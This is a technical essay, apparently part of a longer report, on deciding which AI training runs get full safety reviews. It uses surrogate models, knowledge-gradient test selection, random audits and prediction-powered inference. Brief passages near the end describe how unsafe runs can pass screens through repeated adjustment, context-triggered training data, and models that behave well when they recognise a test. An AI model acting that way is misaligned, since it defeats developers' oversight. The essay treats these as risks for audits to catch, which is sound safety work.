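For a single run, let *p* be the probability that the model has a serious problem, *d* the chance that a full review would detect it, *c* the cost of the review, and *L* the cost of passing a run that has such a problem. The developer should review the run if

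p · d · L > c

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. Equivalently, the developer should review every run whose risk is above c / (d · L). If a missed run costs as much as ten reviews and a review detects every problem, this threshold is 10 percent. Run A in the earlier Gaussian process example started with a risk of 4.8 percent, so the developer would not have reviewed it. The review of the similar run B then raised run A's risk to 15.9 percent, so the developer should now review run A.

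Suppose instead that a review detects only 60 percent of problems. The product *p · d* is then 15.9 × 0.6 = 9.5 percent, which is just below 10, so under the same rule the developer should skip the review. But run A is as likely to have a problem as before. The table gives the average cost of each option, in units of one ordinary review:

| Option | Cost of the review | Expected cost of a missed problem | Total |
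|---|---|---|---|
| Pass without review | 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| Review that detects 60% | 1 | 0.63 | 1.63 |
| Review that detects 90% but costs a fifth more | 1.2 | 0.16 | 1.36 |
| Review that detects everything | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

Passing the run and giving it the weak review are about equally bad. The more sensitive review is better than both, even though it costs more. A low detection rate is therefore a reason to improve the review rather than to worry less about the run. The developer can also decline to use the model, which is the best choice if the more sensitive review is unavailable and the run's benefits are worth less than the cost of 1.59 reviews.

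The rule uses the probability that a run has a problem, but a surrogate model fitted to review results predicts whether a review will find one. If reviews detect 60 percent of problems (*d* = 0.6) and the surrogate model gives a 16 percent chance that the run will fail review, the chance that it has a problem is about 16 / 0.6 = 27 percent, ignoring false alarms. The 16 percent already includes *d* and should not be multiplied by it again, so the developer should review the run. A developer could estimate *d* by reviewing models that it has deliberately given a problem.

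The harm from a miss also varies between runs. A bad model that a few employees use for a week does less harm than one that reaches millions of customers. If a miss is considered 1,000 times as bad as having to do a review, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. A run whose prediction has a standard deviation of 3 could then pass a limit of 12 only if its predicted score were below 2.7. A surrogate model fitted to ten reviews can't reliably estimate such a small probability, because the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the normal distribution's tail. The method is therefore better suited to intermediate runs, where a mistake is serious but the developer can still correct it, than to deciding whether to release a model.

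### What a test is worth

The review rule treats each run separately, but reviewing run B changed the decision about run A. A developer might also do a proxy test before deciding on a review. To compare these possibilities, we can add up the expected loss over all runs, assuming that the developer makes the better choice for each:

W = Σ min( p·L, c + p·(1 − d)·L )

The first expression in the brackets is the expected loss from passing a run, and the second is the expected loss from reviewing it. A test is useful if its result would lower *W* on average. Its score is

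( W now − average W after the test ) / cost of the test

The developer calculates this score for every combination of run and test, and does the test with the highest score.

This is a version of the knowledge gradient, which is how much one more measurement is expected to improve the best available decision. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) contrasts it with expected improvement, a more common rule that assumes the final choice is limited to options already measured. With the knowledge gradient, the final choice can be an option that nobody has measured, as when a developer passes a run without review. *Multi-Information Source Optimization* (2016) divides the knowledge gradient by the cost of the measurement and uses the result to choose both the option and the information source.

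For example, suppose that reviews detect every problem, a missed problem costs as much as ten reviews, and a proxy test costs a twentieth of a review. Run C has had no proxy test, and its predicted score is 7 with a standard deviation of 4.2. Its risk of exceeding 12 is about 12 percent, so the developer would review it, at a cost of 1. A proxy test would reduce the standard deviation to 3 and move the prediction up or down. The developer would then review the run only if the risk were still above 10 percent, which has a 35 percent chance of happening. Excluding the test itself, this plan costs an average of 0.35 for reviews and 0.18 for missed problems, or 0.53 in total. The proxy test therefore saves 0.47 of a review and costs 0.05.

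Reviewing one run can also improve decisions about similar runs. A run with a risk of 4.8 percent isn't worth reviewing on its own, because the review would prevent an average loss equivalent to only 0.48 reviews. But if another run has the same prediction and the discrepancies of the two runs have a correlation of 0.8, the review also saves an average of 0.25 reviews by improving the decision about that second run. With three such runs, the total saving is about 1.2 reviews, so the review is worthwhile. A developer should therefore prefer to review runs that resemble many others near the limit.

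The knowledge gradient can undervalue a test because it looks only one test ahead. Suppose a run has a risk of 3 percent, and a bad result on some proxy would raise it to 8 percent. If the decision would be the same after either result, the test's score is zero. Yet two bad results, if independent, would raise the risk to about 20 percent, which could change the decision. The developer can avoid this problem by also scoring small groups of tests together.

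Xie and Frazier (2013), in *Sequential Bayes-Optimal Policies for Multiple Comparisons with a Known Standard*, solved a similar problem exactly. They used methods from optimal stopping to plan the whole sequence of simulations needed to find which of several systems perform better than a fixed threshold. In their poster *Sequential Bayes-Optimal Policies for Multiple Comparisons with a Control*, the reward is the number of systems classified correctly, minus a penalty for the simulations. One application is to find which of 625 combinations of ambulance plan and call rate allow ambulances to answer at least 70 percent of calls on time.

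Xie and Frazier weight both kinds of error equally, so they classify a system by whether its chance of meeting the standard is above 50 percent. A developer would need to use a different threshold, such as 10 percent risk. Xie and Frazier also assume one kind of test and estimate each system separately, so a result for one system doesn't change the estimates for the others. A developer would need to handle several proxies and correlated runs, which probably makes an exact solution infeasible, but the one-step rule is a practical approximation.

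### Searching for the limit instead of the best run

Most published rules for choosing tests come from Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the option with the best result. For example, expected improvement scores a test by how much its result is expected to beat the best so far. *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Causal Priors* (Hossen, Javidian and colleagues, 2026) uses a knowledge gradient divided by cost and handles several goals at once, but it also searches for the best configurations.

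Such a rule would waste safety tests on runs whose status is already clear. Suppose three runs have predicted scores of 1, 10 and 30, each with a standard deviation of 3, and the limit is 12. A search for the safest model would test the first run, which is almost certainly under the limit, and a search for the worst model would test the third, which is almost certainly over it. Neither search would test the second run, the only one in doubt, which has a 25 percent chance of exceeding the limit.

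Engineers have rules for finding where a function crosses a limit. Chaudhuri, Marques and Willcox (2019), in *mfEGRA*, use one called the expected feasibility function:

E[ max( ε − |y − t|, 0 ) ]

Here *y* is the uncertain result, *t* is the limit, and ε is twice the standard deviation of the prediction. The function is large when the prediction is close to the limit or very uncertain. Of the three runs above, the second would have the largest value, so it would be tested next.

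However, the expected feasibility function ignores how much worse it is to pass a bad run than to review a safe one. Reviewing run B moves run A's prediction closer to the limit and makes it less uncertain. These two effects almost cancel out, so run A's score only changes from 1.64 to 1.65, but the review rule now sends run A to review instead of passing it. A run with a prediction of 17 ± 3 also scores 1.64, although its risk is 95 percent and further tests are unlikely to change the decision.

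Another approach is to choose the test that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most for the resources it uses. Stroh, Bect and colleagues (2020) call this the maximal rate of stepwise uncertainty reduction in *Sequential design of multi-fidelity computer experiments*. For simulators without noise, they measure uncertainty as the total of *p(1 − p)* over all inputs, where *p* is the probability of exceeding the limit. This total falls on average after any informative test, so it avoids the zero scores that the knowledge gradient can give. But *p(1 − p)* is largest when *p* is 50 percent, and a developer who reviews runs above a 10 percent risk would already have decided to review such a run. *W* is a better measure for choosing safety reviews because it includes the loss from each mistake.

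Stroh and colleagues' simplest test shows why a developer can't rely on proxies alone. They had a low-fidelity function and a high-fidelity one, with a budget for nine high-fidelity evaluations. Each high-fidelity evaluation used as much of the budget as four low-fidelity ones. Using only the low-fidelity function did not significantly reduce the error in locating the limit. Mixing the two was more efficient on average than using only the high-fidelity function. In 51 of 60 repetitions, the method made two to five high-fidelity evaluations and used the rest of the budget on low-fidelity ones.

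A developer can also choose how many times to repeat a test. *Adaptive Batching for Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2020) treats an average over more repeated measurements as a higher-fidelity test. Its method uses a few repetitions to explore and more to refine its estimate of the limit. A developer could do the same by training one small model on most datasets, and several with different random seeds on datasets whose predictions are close to the limit.

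### How engineers estimate the chance of failure

Engineers often need to know how likely a system is to fail when its operating conditions are uncertain. Simulating random conditions is the simplest approach, but it takes many simulations when failures are rare. In *CAMERA*, Renganathan, Rao and Navon (2022) give the example of estimating a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 with a typical error of 1 in 10,000, which takes about 100,000 simulations. They developed a multi-fidelity method for such problems and tested it on a gas turbine blade and an aircraft wing.

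*Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (Chaudhuri and Willcox, 2026) reviews three ways to use models that need little compute for this purpose: control variates, importance sampling and active learning.

With control variates, the engineer runs the cheap model on many inputs and the expensive model on some of the same ones, then uses the difference to correct the cheap estimate. For one cheap model with the best division of the budget, the expected squared error, as a fraction of the error from spending the same budget on the expensive model alone, is

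[ √(1 − r²) + √( r² · c_L / c_H ) ]²

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results and *c_L / c_H* is the ratio of their costs. If r² is 0.8 and the cheap model costs a twentieth as much, the fraction is 0.42.

The gain is much smaller for failure rates, because *r* is then the correlation between the models' pass-or-fail verdicts. If 5 percent of runs fail and the scores are normally distributed with the same r² of 0.8, the verdicts have a correlation of only about 0.6. The fraction is then 0.87, so the proxy reduces the squared error in the failure rate by only 13 percent, although it would more than halve the squared error in the average score.

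Importance sampling uses the low-fidelity model to find conditions where failure is likely, and concentrates the high-fidelity simulations there. The engineer then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Errors in the low-fidelity model make the estimate less efficient but don't bias it, as long as every condition that could cause a failure has some chance of being selected. A developer that never reviewed runs with good proxy results would violate this requirement.

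Active learning most closely matches the developer's problem. The engineer fits a multi-fidelity surrogate model, uses it to choose the next simulation and its fidelity, and repeats. Chaudhuri and Willcox explain that the surrogate model doesn't need to be accurate everywhere. A low-fidelity model may be enough to classify most inputs as clearly safe or clearly failed, which leaves a narrow region where high-fidelity simulations are useful.

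In mfEGRA, Chaudhuri and colleagues split the choice into two stages. They choose the input with the highest expected feasibility, then choose the model that would give the most information about the region near the limit for its cost. They compared this method with an active learning method that used only the expensive model:

| Problem | Cost with the expensive model only | Cost with mfEGRA | Saving |
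|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical test function, with two cheap versions costing 1/100 and 1/1,000 | 48 | 26 | 46% |
| Acoustic horn, with a cheap model 40 times faster | 25 | 19 | 24% |

Each number is the amount of computation a method needed, in the median repetition, to estimate the failure probability to within 0.1 percent of its true value. The unit is the computation used by one high-fidelity simulation.

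Chaudhuri and colleagues also tried choosing inputs from a fixed list of random samples, which is more like a developer choosing from a list of runs. The savings on the horn were then 45 percent with three uncertain inputs and 48 percent with four inputs and rarer failures.

How much computing time a method saves depends a lot on what it is compared with. Stroh and colleagues studied a fire in a storage building, where people need at least five metres of visibility to escape. Their most accurate simulation took 49 hours, and the crudest took 69 minutes. They started with 130 simulations at the three cruder levels, which took about as much computing time as ten accurate ones. They then used their rule to choose more simulations, which took as much time as another 24 accurate ones. The total was less than a quarter of the computing time for the 150 random simulations they used as a reference.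 But mfEGRA was compared with a baseline that already chose its simulations carefully, which is harder to beat than random sampling.

The cruder simulations in the fire example can also be misleading. Stroh and colleagues repeated the study from four starting sets. In three of them, the initial estimate of the failure probability was incompatible with the reference, though it generally moved closer as they added simulations. A developer that stopped after a round of proxy tests could have a similarly wrong estimate and no reference to check it against.

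These engineering problems are easier than safety review. In the mfEGRA test function and the three-input horn, 30 and 38 percent of random inputs failed, so both sides of the limit had plenty of examples. The problems had only two or three inputs, and their simulators always gave the same result for the same inputs. A developer may have half a dozen inputs, a failure rate of 5 percent, and results that change with the random seed. The savings in the table are therefore more likely to be an upper bound than a forecast of what a developer would save.

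Engineers also use measures of severity, which would be useful for safety because a failure probability doesn't distinguish a run that barely exceeds the limit from one that greatly exceeds it. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe alternatives such as conditional value-at-risk, the average result in the worst few percent of cases. A developer could penalize a miss more heavily the further the run exceeds the limit. In the earlier example, the review of run B multiplied run A's chance of exceeding 12 by 3.3 but its expected excess over 12 by only 2.5, because the prediction became more certain. Chaudhuri and Willcox say researchers still need to develop efficient rules for choosing tests with such measures.

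### A system for choosing pretraining data

The nearest working system for language models chooses the pretraining data mixture that gives the best performance. *Data Mixture Optimization* (Yen, Siah and colleagues, 2025) combined a Gaussian process with a rule for choosing the next mixture, model size and training length together. *ADMIRE-BayesOpt* (2025) takes a similar approach to the same problem.

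Yen and colleagues pretrained 472 models on random mixtures of text from Wikipedia, StackExchange, GitHub, ArXiv and books, then measured their loss on seven kinds of text and their accuracy on three benchmarks. The models had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, with 68 runs at the largest size. The main text gives the training length as 196 steps, but the appendix gives 19,700 steps and 10 to 20 billion tokens. The 196 probably counts blocks of 100 steps, so these were substantial runs.

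They first tested whether smaller models help predict the results of larger ones. For this they used a small neural network instead of the Gaussian process. They trained it on half of the 1-billion-parameter runs, with or without smaller runs, and tested it on the other half. Some of the R² values were:

| Outcome | Half of the 1B runs only | With the 700M runs added | With all smaller runs added |
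|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on GitHub | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Loss on ArXiv | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Loss on Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Loss on C4 (web text) | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on ARC Easy | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Adding the 700-million-parameter runs improved every prediction, especially for loss. But these models were 70 percent of the target size, so using them as proxies didn't save much computation. They also increased the predictor's training data from 34 runs to 86, and the experiment doesn't show whether spending the same computation on more full-size runs would have worked as well. The 352 runs with even smaller models added almost nothing once the predictor had the 700-million-parameter runs. A developer whose only proxies are much smaller models therefore has little reason to expect gains like those in the second column of results.

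Yen and colleagues also compared many short runs with fewer long ones. Each predictor had some complete runs and a set of partial runs, and the partial runs took roughly the same total computation in each case:

| Partial runs | Length of each, in the paper's steps | R² for final losses |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 196 | 0.69 |
| 22 | 130 | 0.77 |
| 32 | 85 | 0.82 |

Using more runs to cover more mixtures helped more than training each run to the end. This may not hold for side effects. Loss changes fairly smoothly during training, but the misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiment often appeared only in the second half of a run. If a problem appears late, doubling the number of short runs would mostly add runs that stop before it appears.

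The Gaussian process has a kernel for each of the three inputs, multiplied together:

k = k_mixture × k_size × k_steps

The surrogate treats two runs as similar only if they are close in mixture, model size and training length. Its mean function is linear, so it can learn that larger models and longer runs usually do better. The search starts with 20 random configurations. At each step, it finds the mixture with the highest expected improvement for each combination of size and length, divides that improvement by the cost, and picks the run with the highest ratio.

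Yen and colleagues describe two adjustments in their appendix. Expected improvement per unit of cost can favour low-cost tests for too long, so they raised the cost to a power that starts at 1 and falls by 1 percent at every step. After 50 steps the power is about 0.6, and a 1,000-fold difference in cost changes the score by a factor of only about 65. The Gaussian process also sometimes became so overconfident that no test seemed worthwhile. When this happened, they shortened its length scales by 5 percent to make it explore more. In a safety screen, the same overconfidence would look like a good reason to stop testing.

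Yen and colleagues compared their system with two others. One stopped unpromising runs early but always used full-size models, and the other tried random mixtures at full size and length. Their system found the best configuration 2.6 times faster than the early-stopping system and 3.3 times faster than random search.

However, they measured these speedups in a simulator, because training a new language model for every test would have taken too much computation. The simulator was a neural network fitted to 422 of the 472 runs, and its predictions for the other 50 had an R² of at least 0.95. It can only reproduce patterns from the runs it was fitted to, and it probably smooths out much of their noise. The speedups are good evidence that the search works when small and large models are closely related, but weaker evidence about real training, where a new dataset can have an effect that no earlier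 run had.

A safety version would have to predict misbehaviour after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning instead of loss after pretraining, and look for runs near the limit instead of the best mixture. Yen and colleagues suggest fine-tuning and the knowledge gradient as future work, but they don't discuss safety review.

### The whole procedure

The procedure below is a proposal for safety review. It combines the review rule with methods that researchers have tested in engineering and on pretraining data. All costs and losses are in units of one full review.

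1. Describe each run by its starting model, data, training method and settings, including what the scoring programs can read. List the available tests and their costs.
2. Set the limit *t*, estimate the detection rate *d*, and choose a cost *L* for each run according to how people would use the model.
3. Do the cheapest proxy test on every run. Review a few runs in full, including some that look safe.
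4. Fit the surrogate model. Predict each reviewed run from the others, with and without each proxy, and leave out any proxy that doesn't improve the predictions.
5. Calculate each run's risk *p* and the total expected loss *W*.
6. For every combination of run and test, draw possible results from the surrogate model, update the model with each one, and find the average *W*. Divide the expected fall in *W* by the cost of the test.
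7. If the highest ratio is at least 1 and the budget allows, do that test. If it is a full review, do any missing proxy tests on the same run as well. Add the results and return to step 4.
8. Otherwise, stop. Pass the unreviewed runs for which *p · d · L* is below the cost of a review, apart from a few chosen for random audits. Hold back the others until there is room to review them.

With 200 runs, five kinds of test and 100 simulated results for each combination, step 6 takes 100,000 updates of a small statistical model. These updates take very little computation compared with a training run.

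Step 4 guards against the harm a bad proxy can do. But with ten reviews the comparison is noisy, so a developer should not restore or remove a proxy because of a small difference.

Step 7 does one test at a time, but a full review can take weeks, and a developer would usually want several going at once. To choose a group, the developer can pick the best test, treat the predicted result as if it had been observed, and then pick the next. This reduces the uncertainty about similar runs, so the group won't be made up entirely of near-duplicates. Stroh and colleagues found that their rule also worked well with groups of simulations in one of their examples.

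The extra proxy tests in step 7 follow mfEGRA, in which Chaudhuri and colleagues ran every low-fidelity model whenever they ran the high-fidelity one. Each full review then adds a pair of results for every proxy, which helps estimate ρ, the scale factor between proxy and review. Stroh and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not deliberately seek this kind of information, which they think would be important when the budget is very small. A developer could account for it by repeating step 6 with several plausible values of ρ and averaging the results. Reviews of runs with unusually high or low proxy readings would then tend to score better, because they narrow the range of plausible ρ values, which improves predictions for all the other runs.

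## How can one check that the runs passed without review were safe?

A developer that reviews only its most suspicious runs learns how often the surrogate model raises false alarms, but not how often it misses a problem. A missed run would have failed a full review but was passed without one, so nothing in the developer's records distinguishes it from a safe run.

### What selective reviews leave out

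Suppose 12 of 200 runs would fail a full review. The developer reviews the 20 runs with the highest estimated risk, and eight of them fail. The other four failing runs are among the 180 that nobody reviewed, so the developer can't tell that the surrogate model missed them.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, and machine learning researchers call it the selective labels problem. Doctors often order a definitive test only for patients who already seem ill. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the results can then give a false picture of how accurate a quicker test is.

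Averages over the reviewed cases can also be badly wrong. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) considers a policy that audits every case with a proxy score above 0.5 and very few others. If the true outcome always equals the proxy score, the audited cases average about 0.75, while the average over all cases is 0.5. This error makes the cases look worse than they are. The error is in the opposite direction if every low-scoring case has the maximum outcome of 1 and every high-scoring case has an outcome of one minus its score. The audited cases then average about 0.25, while the true average is 0.625. In a simulation in *Hidden Tails* (2026), the average loss in the worst cases was 0.64 among the observed outcomes and 0.78 among all outcomes.

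A surrogate model can correct for this in principle, because it includes the proxy results that determined which runs the developer reviewed. But it has to assume that proxies and full reviews are related in the same way among unsuspicious runs as among suspicious ones, and the developer can't test that assumption by reviewing only suspicious runs.

### Random audits

The remedy is to review some of the other runs too. A random audit is a full review of a run drawn at random from those the surrogate model would have passed. If a share *p* of these runs would fail, the chance that *n* audits find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

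p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Audits with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

If all *n* audits are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate among passed runs is roughly 3 / *n*, so halving it takes twice as many audits. A single failure in 30 audits raises the bound from 9.5 to 15 percent. Even a good screen can miss a strict bound by chance. If the true failure rate among passed runs is 0.5 percent, 299 audits have only a 22 percent chance of all being clean.

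For a fixed batch of runs, the numbers are slightly better. If a developer passes 190 runs and 30 random audits find nothing, up to 16 of the 190 could still be bad, or 8.4 percent. To rule out two or more bad runs, it would have to audit 148 of them. A developer with the resources for only ten reviews per batch can't do that, but ten audits would still probably reveal a very poor screen. If 20 percent of the passed runs were bad, ten audits would find at least one of them 89 percent of the time. The developer could also combine audits across batches. At five per batch, it would take 60 batches to reach 299, and the total would be informative only if the screen worked equally well throughout.

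The US Internal Revenue Service has long combined random and targeted tax audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year, sampling some groups more heavily than others. The agency uses these audits to fit a risk score and to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It also audits returns that look risky, but doesn't use those results for either purpose. Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could do both jobs. When they always chose the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, their estimates of the total were substantially biased. Including a small share of random audits greatly reduced the bias, but without a guarantee.

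One method for selecting tax audits gives every return a known chance of an audit, with a higher chance for riskier returns, and weights each result by one over that chance. This guarantees an unbiased estimate. If a developer audits 10 of 190 passed runs at random, each run has a 1 in 19 chance of an audit, so each failure found counts as 19 missed runs. The estimate is right on average but very noisy. The next batch might have no failures among its ten audits, which would give an estimate of zero.

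*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighting to adjust a screen as results come in. Its simplest rule audits every case whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random share γ of the rest. An error found in these spot checks raises the threshold, and an error found below the threshold lowers it slightly. If γ is 5 percent and the goal is to miss at most 10 percent of errors, one error found in a spot check raises the threshold as much as 170 errors found below it would lower it.

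The difference between the share of errors that escape and the target is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / (expected number of errors)

where η is the size of the threshold adjustments. This holds even if the scores are useless or the system changes over time, but it assumes that the auditor is always right. It also requires many errors. With γ at 5 percent, 1/γ alone is 20, so a developer with ten failing runs gets no guarantee at all, and one with 400 gets a guarantee to within about five percentage points.

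The rule is more useful for screening individual responses. Gibbs and colleagues tested it and two refinements on 7,040 responses to unsafe requests. An AI judge provided the confidence scores, and human labels determined which responses were actually unsafe. The share of unsafe responses missed was close to the target. On a second set of 1,361 responses, which included attacks designed to fool automated judges, the two refinements missed slightly more than the target allowed.

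### Estimating the average with fewer reviews

Proxies can make a random sample of reviews more informative about the average result across all runs. The simplest version of prediction-powered inference adds two averages:

estimate = (average prediction over all runs) + (average of review result − prediction over the reviewed runs)

Suppose the surrogate model predicts an average of 5 percent misaligned answers, and reviews of 20 randomly chosen runs find results that are on average 0.8 percentage points worse than predicted. The corrected estimate is then 5.8 percent. Adding the average error found in the reviews corrects any overall bias in the predictions, so the estimate is right on average even if the surrogate model is poor, though it is then less precise.

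In the worked example in the section on Gaussian processes, the full-review results had a standard deviation of 6.7 points, but only 3 points after accounting for the proxy. With twenty reviews and no proxy, the estimated average would have a standard error of 6.7 / √20 = 1.5 points. Using the proxy reduces this to 3 / √20 = 0.67 points, which would take 100 reviews to match without it.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the general rule that the number of reviews needed falls to 1 − r² of what it would otherwise be, where *r* is the correlation between prediction and review. Here *r* is 0.89 and r² is 0.8, which gives the factor of five. The rule assumes that there are far more proxy readings than reviews and that the predictions get the best possible weight. Engineers use the same method, called control variates, to estimate failure probabilities.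 Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that the weight has the same drawback in both settings, because the user has to estimate it, often from the same few reviews. The table shows how much estimating the weight and other practical limits matter when r² is 0.8. The rows about estimated weights assume normally distributed results.

| Situation | 20 random reviews are worth about |
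|---|---|
| Unlimited proxy readings, best weight known | 100 |
| Proxy readings on only 180 other runs, best weight known | 71 |
| Unlimited readings, weight estimated from the same 20 reviews | 68 |
| Unlimited readings, weight for each half of the reviews estimated from the other half | 50 |
| Unlimited readings, estimating the failure rate instead of the average score | 31 |

Splitting the reviews in half gives more reliable confidence intervals. When Mani and colleagues tested the unsplit version on protein data, with 20 labels and a correlation of 0.81 between the proxy and the labels, its intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, less often than the split version's. They also found that a weak proxy makes the estimate worse than using the reviews alone. With 20 reviews and normally distributed data, the proxy improves the estimate only if its correlation with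 the review results is above 0.24 without splitting, or 0.35 with it.

The last row of the table is the most relevant for safety. It is low because a failure rate depends on the weaker correlation between pass-or-fail verdicts, which is about 0.6 if 5 percent of runs fail. Small samples can also make the estimate look more certain than it is. If the proxy and the review agree on all 20 runs, the usual formula gives the correction zero variance, as if it were exact, but 20 agreements are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 14 percent. In that case, a developer should use the audit arithmetic above instead.

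These checks estimate the average discrepancy but do not certify any single run. The standard error of that average is 0.67 points with 20 reviews and would be 0.09 points with 1,000. An individual run's discrepancy would still have a standard deviation of about 3 points. If a run has a predicted result of 7 and the limit is 12, its chance of exceeding the limit stays near 5 percent however precisely the developer knows the average.

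### When may a prediction replace a review?

Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, studied when someone searching for a good design can rely on a surrogate model. They proved theorems for a user who picks the candidate with the highest predicted value from a pool, and tested them on three collections of machine learning models whose performance was already known, the largest with 15,625 image classifiers. Their work doesn't concern safety, and a safety screen has a harder task because it must decide about every run.

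Ma and Zhao's main rule is that the user may choose candidates with predictions but may certify them only with true evaluations. If every certified conclusion is based on confidence intervals calculated from true evaluations, the user can set in advance the probability that all of them are correct, for example at 95 percent. A bad surrogate model wastes evaluations but doesn't lower that probability. The theorem assumes that the intervals are valid throughout the search, and Ma and Zhao construct such intervals for evaluations with independent noise and no extreme outliers.

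They also show what can go wrong without this rule. Suppose the surrogate model ranks two candidates the wrong way round, and the user repeatedly records its predictions as if they were measurements. The averages stay the same while the confidence intervals shrink, until the user certifies the worse candidate without having evaluated either. In the same way, a developer that recorded the runs it passed without review as clean reviews, then refitted the surrogate model, would become more confident without any new evidence. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by using real reviews to correct the predictions.

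Another theorem shows that high accuracy doesn't guarantee good choices. Suppose half of 1,000 candidates have a value of 1 and half have a value of 0, and the surrogate model is exactly right except that it predicts 1.1 for one worthless candidate. Its R² is 0.995, but the user picks the worthless candidate because it has the highest prediction. The choice depends on the ranking. The user's choice is within ε of the best in every possible pool if and only if the surrogate model gives the better of two candidates the higher prediction whenever their true values differ by more than ε.

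This condition is too strict for a safety screen because the order of two safe runs doesn't matter, only whether any failing run has a lower predicted risk than a safe one. It is also too weak, because even a perfect ranking doesn't show where the limit falls.

An audit must also account for how the user selects candidates. If a surrogate model badly overrates a share *p* of candidates, the chance that its top pick from a pool of *N* is overrated can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. In the experiments, two surrogate models of the same type overrated 24.7 and 25.2 percent of random candidates. With pools of 1,000, the first never picked an overrated candidate and the second always did. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend auditing the candidates that the surrogate model picks. Certifying that at most 1 percent of picks are overrated takes about 300 clean audits, by the same arithmetic as for random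 audits of passed runs.

A screen that passes nearly every run does little to amplify the surrogate's errors. If the surrogate wrongly rates one run in a batch of 200 as very safe and the developer passes 190 runs, one in 190 of the passed runs is bad. But if the developer releases the model with the lowest predicted risk in each batch, and each run independently has a 1 in 200 chance of being misjudged this way, the chance of releasing a bad model from a batch could be as high as 63 percent. Auditing randomly chosen passed runs would reveal little about that risk, so the developer should fully review every model it picks for release.

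Certifying that a particular comparison by the surrogate model is correct takes about as many evaluations as making the comparison directly. By similar reasoning, certifying that one passed run is below the limit should take about as much work as reviewing it. If the user has to certify the best item on a fixed list, and the items share no structure, predictions can't reduce the number of true evaluations.

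Predictions save evaluations when the user only needs to find some good design and can generate unlimited candidates. On the image classifiers, using predictions to certify a design in the top 1 percent took 25 times fewer evaluations than random search, or 14 times fewer after counting the evaluations used to train and audit the surrogate model over 100 designs. A developer that needs only one usable model from many runs can let the surrogate model choose it, review that model in full, and never use the others.

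A developer that wants to use all its passed runs is in the same position as the user with the fixed list. A Gaussian process can still help because it assumes that similar runs have similar results, whereas the theorem assumes no shared structure. How much this assumption helps is still largely an open problem. The developer relies on that assumption for the runs it passes and has no certificate for any of them.

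Certifying a whole batch would take very many audits. One theorem implies that if at most a share *p* of runs turn out worse than predicted by more than some margin, all *N* runs in a batch are within that margin with probability at least 1 − Np. For 190 runs and a probability of 95 percent, *p* has to be below 0.026 percent, and showing that would take more than 11,000 clean audits.

### How a validated screen stops working

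An audit result applies to the surrogate model and the kinds of runs that the developer audited. Ma and Zhao compare it to a licence that expires when the surrogate model is retrained or the candidates change. They certified 12 surrogate models under a guarantee that the chosen design would fall below a stated value at most 20 percent of the time, then added more and more weak candidates to the pools. Some surrogate models broke the guarantee once the change affected about 20 percent of the candidates. Repeating the audit, which took 120 evaluations each time, restored the guarantee in all 48 cases.

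Few developers could carry out 120 full reviews whenever something changes. The procedure in the previous section refits the surrogate model after every test, so strictly speaking, the earlier audits no longer apply. A developer could instead freeze the screen for a fixed period and audit that version, or keep refitting the model and treat older audits as weaker evidence.

A Gaussian process's uncertainty grows for runs unlike those it was fitted to, such as runs with a new training method or a larger model, but only if the run's description records the difference. Activation tests can also miss a change in training method.

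Car designers set rules for when a surrogate model's prediction is not enough. *A Blueprint for Self-Evolving Coding Agents in Vehicle Aerodynamic Drag Prediction* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes relying on a surrogate for small changes, such as a few degrees of spoiler angle. For a redesigned underbody, it proposes using the surrogate only for initial screening and running a full airflow simulation of any promising design. A developer could similarly require a full review of the first several runs with any new starting model, training method or type of scoring program. This rule should depend on facts the developer can check, because a surrogate can make wrong predictions with high confidence outside its range. The developer could then use the reviews to help refit the surrogate for the new conditions.

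A run that exceeds the safety limit is more likely to pass without review if the developer keeps adjusting it. Suppose a run's true result is 14, the limit is 12, and the developer passes runs with a prediction below 8. If prediction errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, this run has a 2.3 percent chance of passing. If the developer keeps changing the run in ways that give the prediction a new, independent error but leave the true result at 14, the chance that at least one version passes is 21 percent after ten attempts and 50 percent after 30.

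One safeguard is a second proxy that the people adjusting the runs never see. If its errors are independent of the first proxy's, it is as likely to flag the thirtieth version of an unsafe run as the first. It stops being independent once people change runs in response to its results. The developer can also record the number of attempts and require a full review after a few. Random audits should include adjusted runs, since audits of untouched runs would not reveal whether unsafe runs were adjusted until they passed.

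Some training data changes a model's behaviour only in particular contexts, and neither proxies nor full reviews will detect the change unless they test those contexts.

### Errors in the full review

The calculations so far assume that the full review is always right. If a review detects only 60 percent of problems, 30 clean audits are compatible with a problem rate as high as 9.5 / 0.6 = 16 percent among passed runs. More audits reduce this figure only if the misses are random. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, every audit could miss the same problem.

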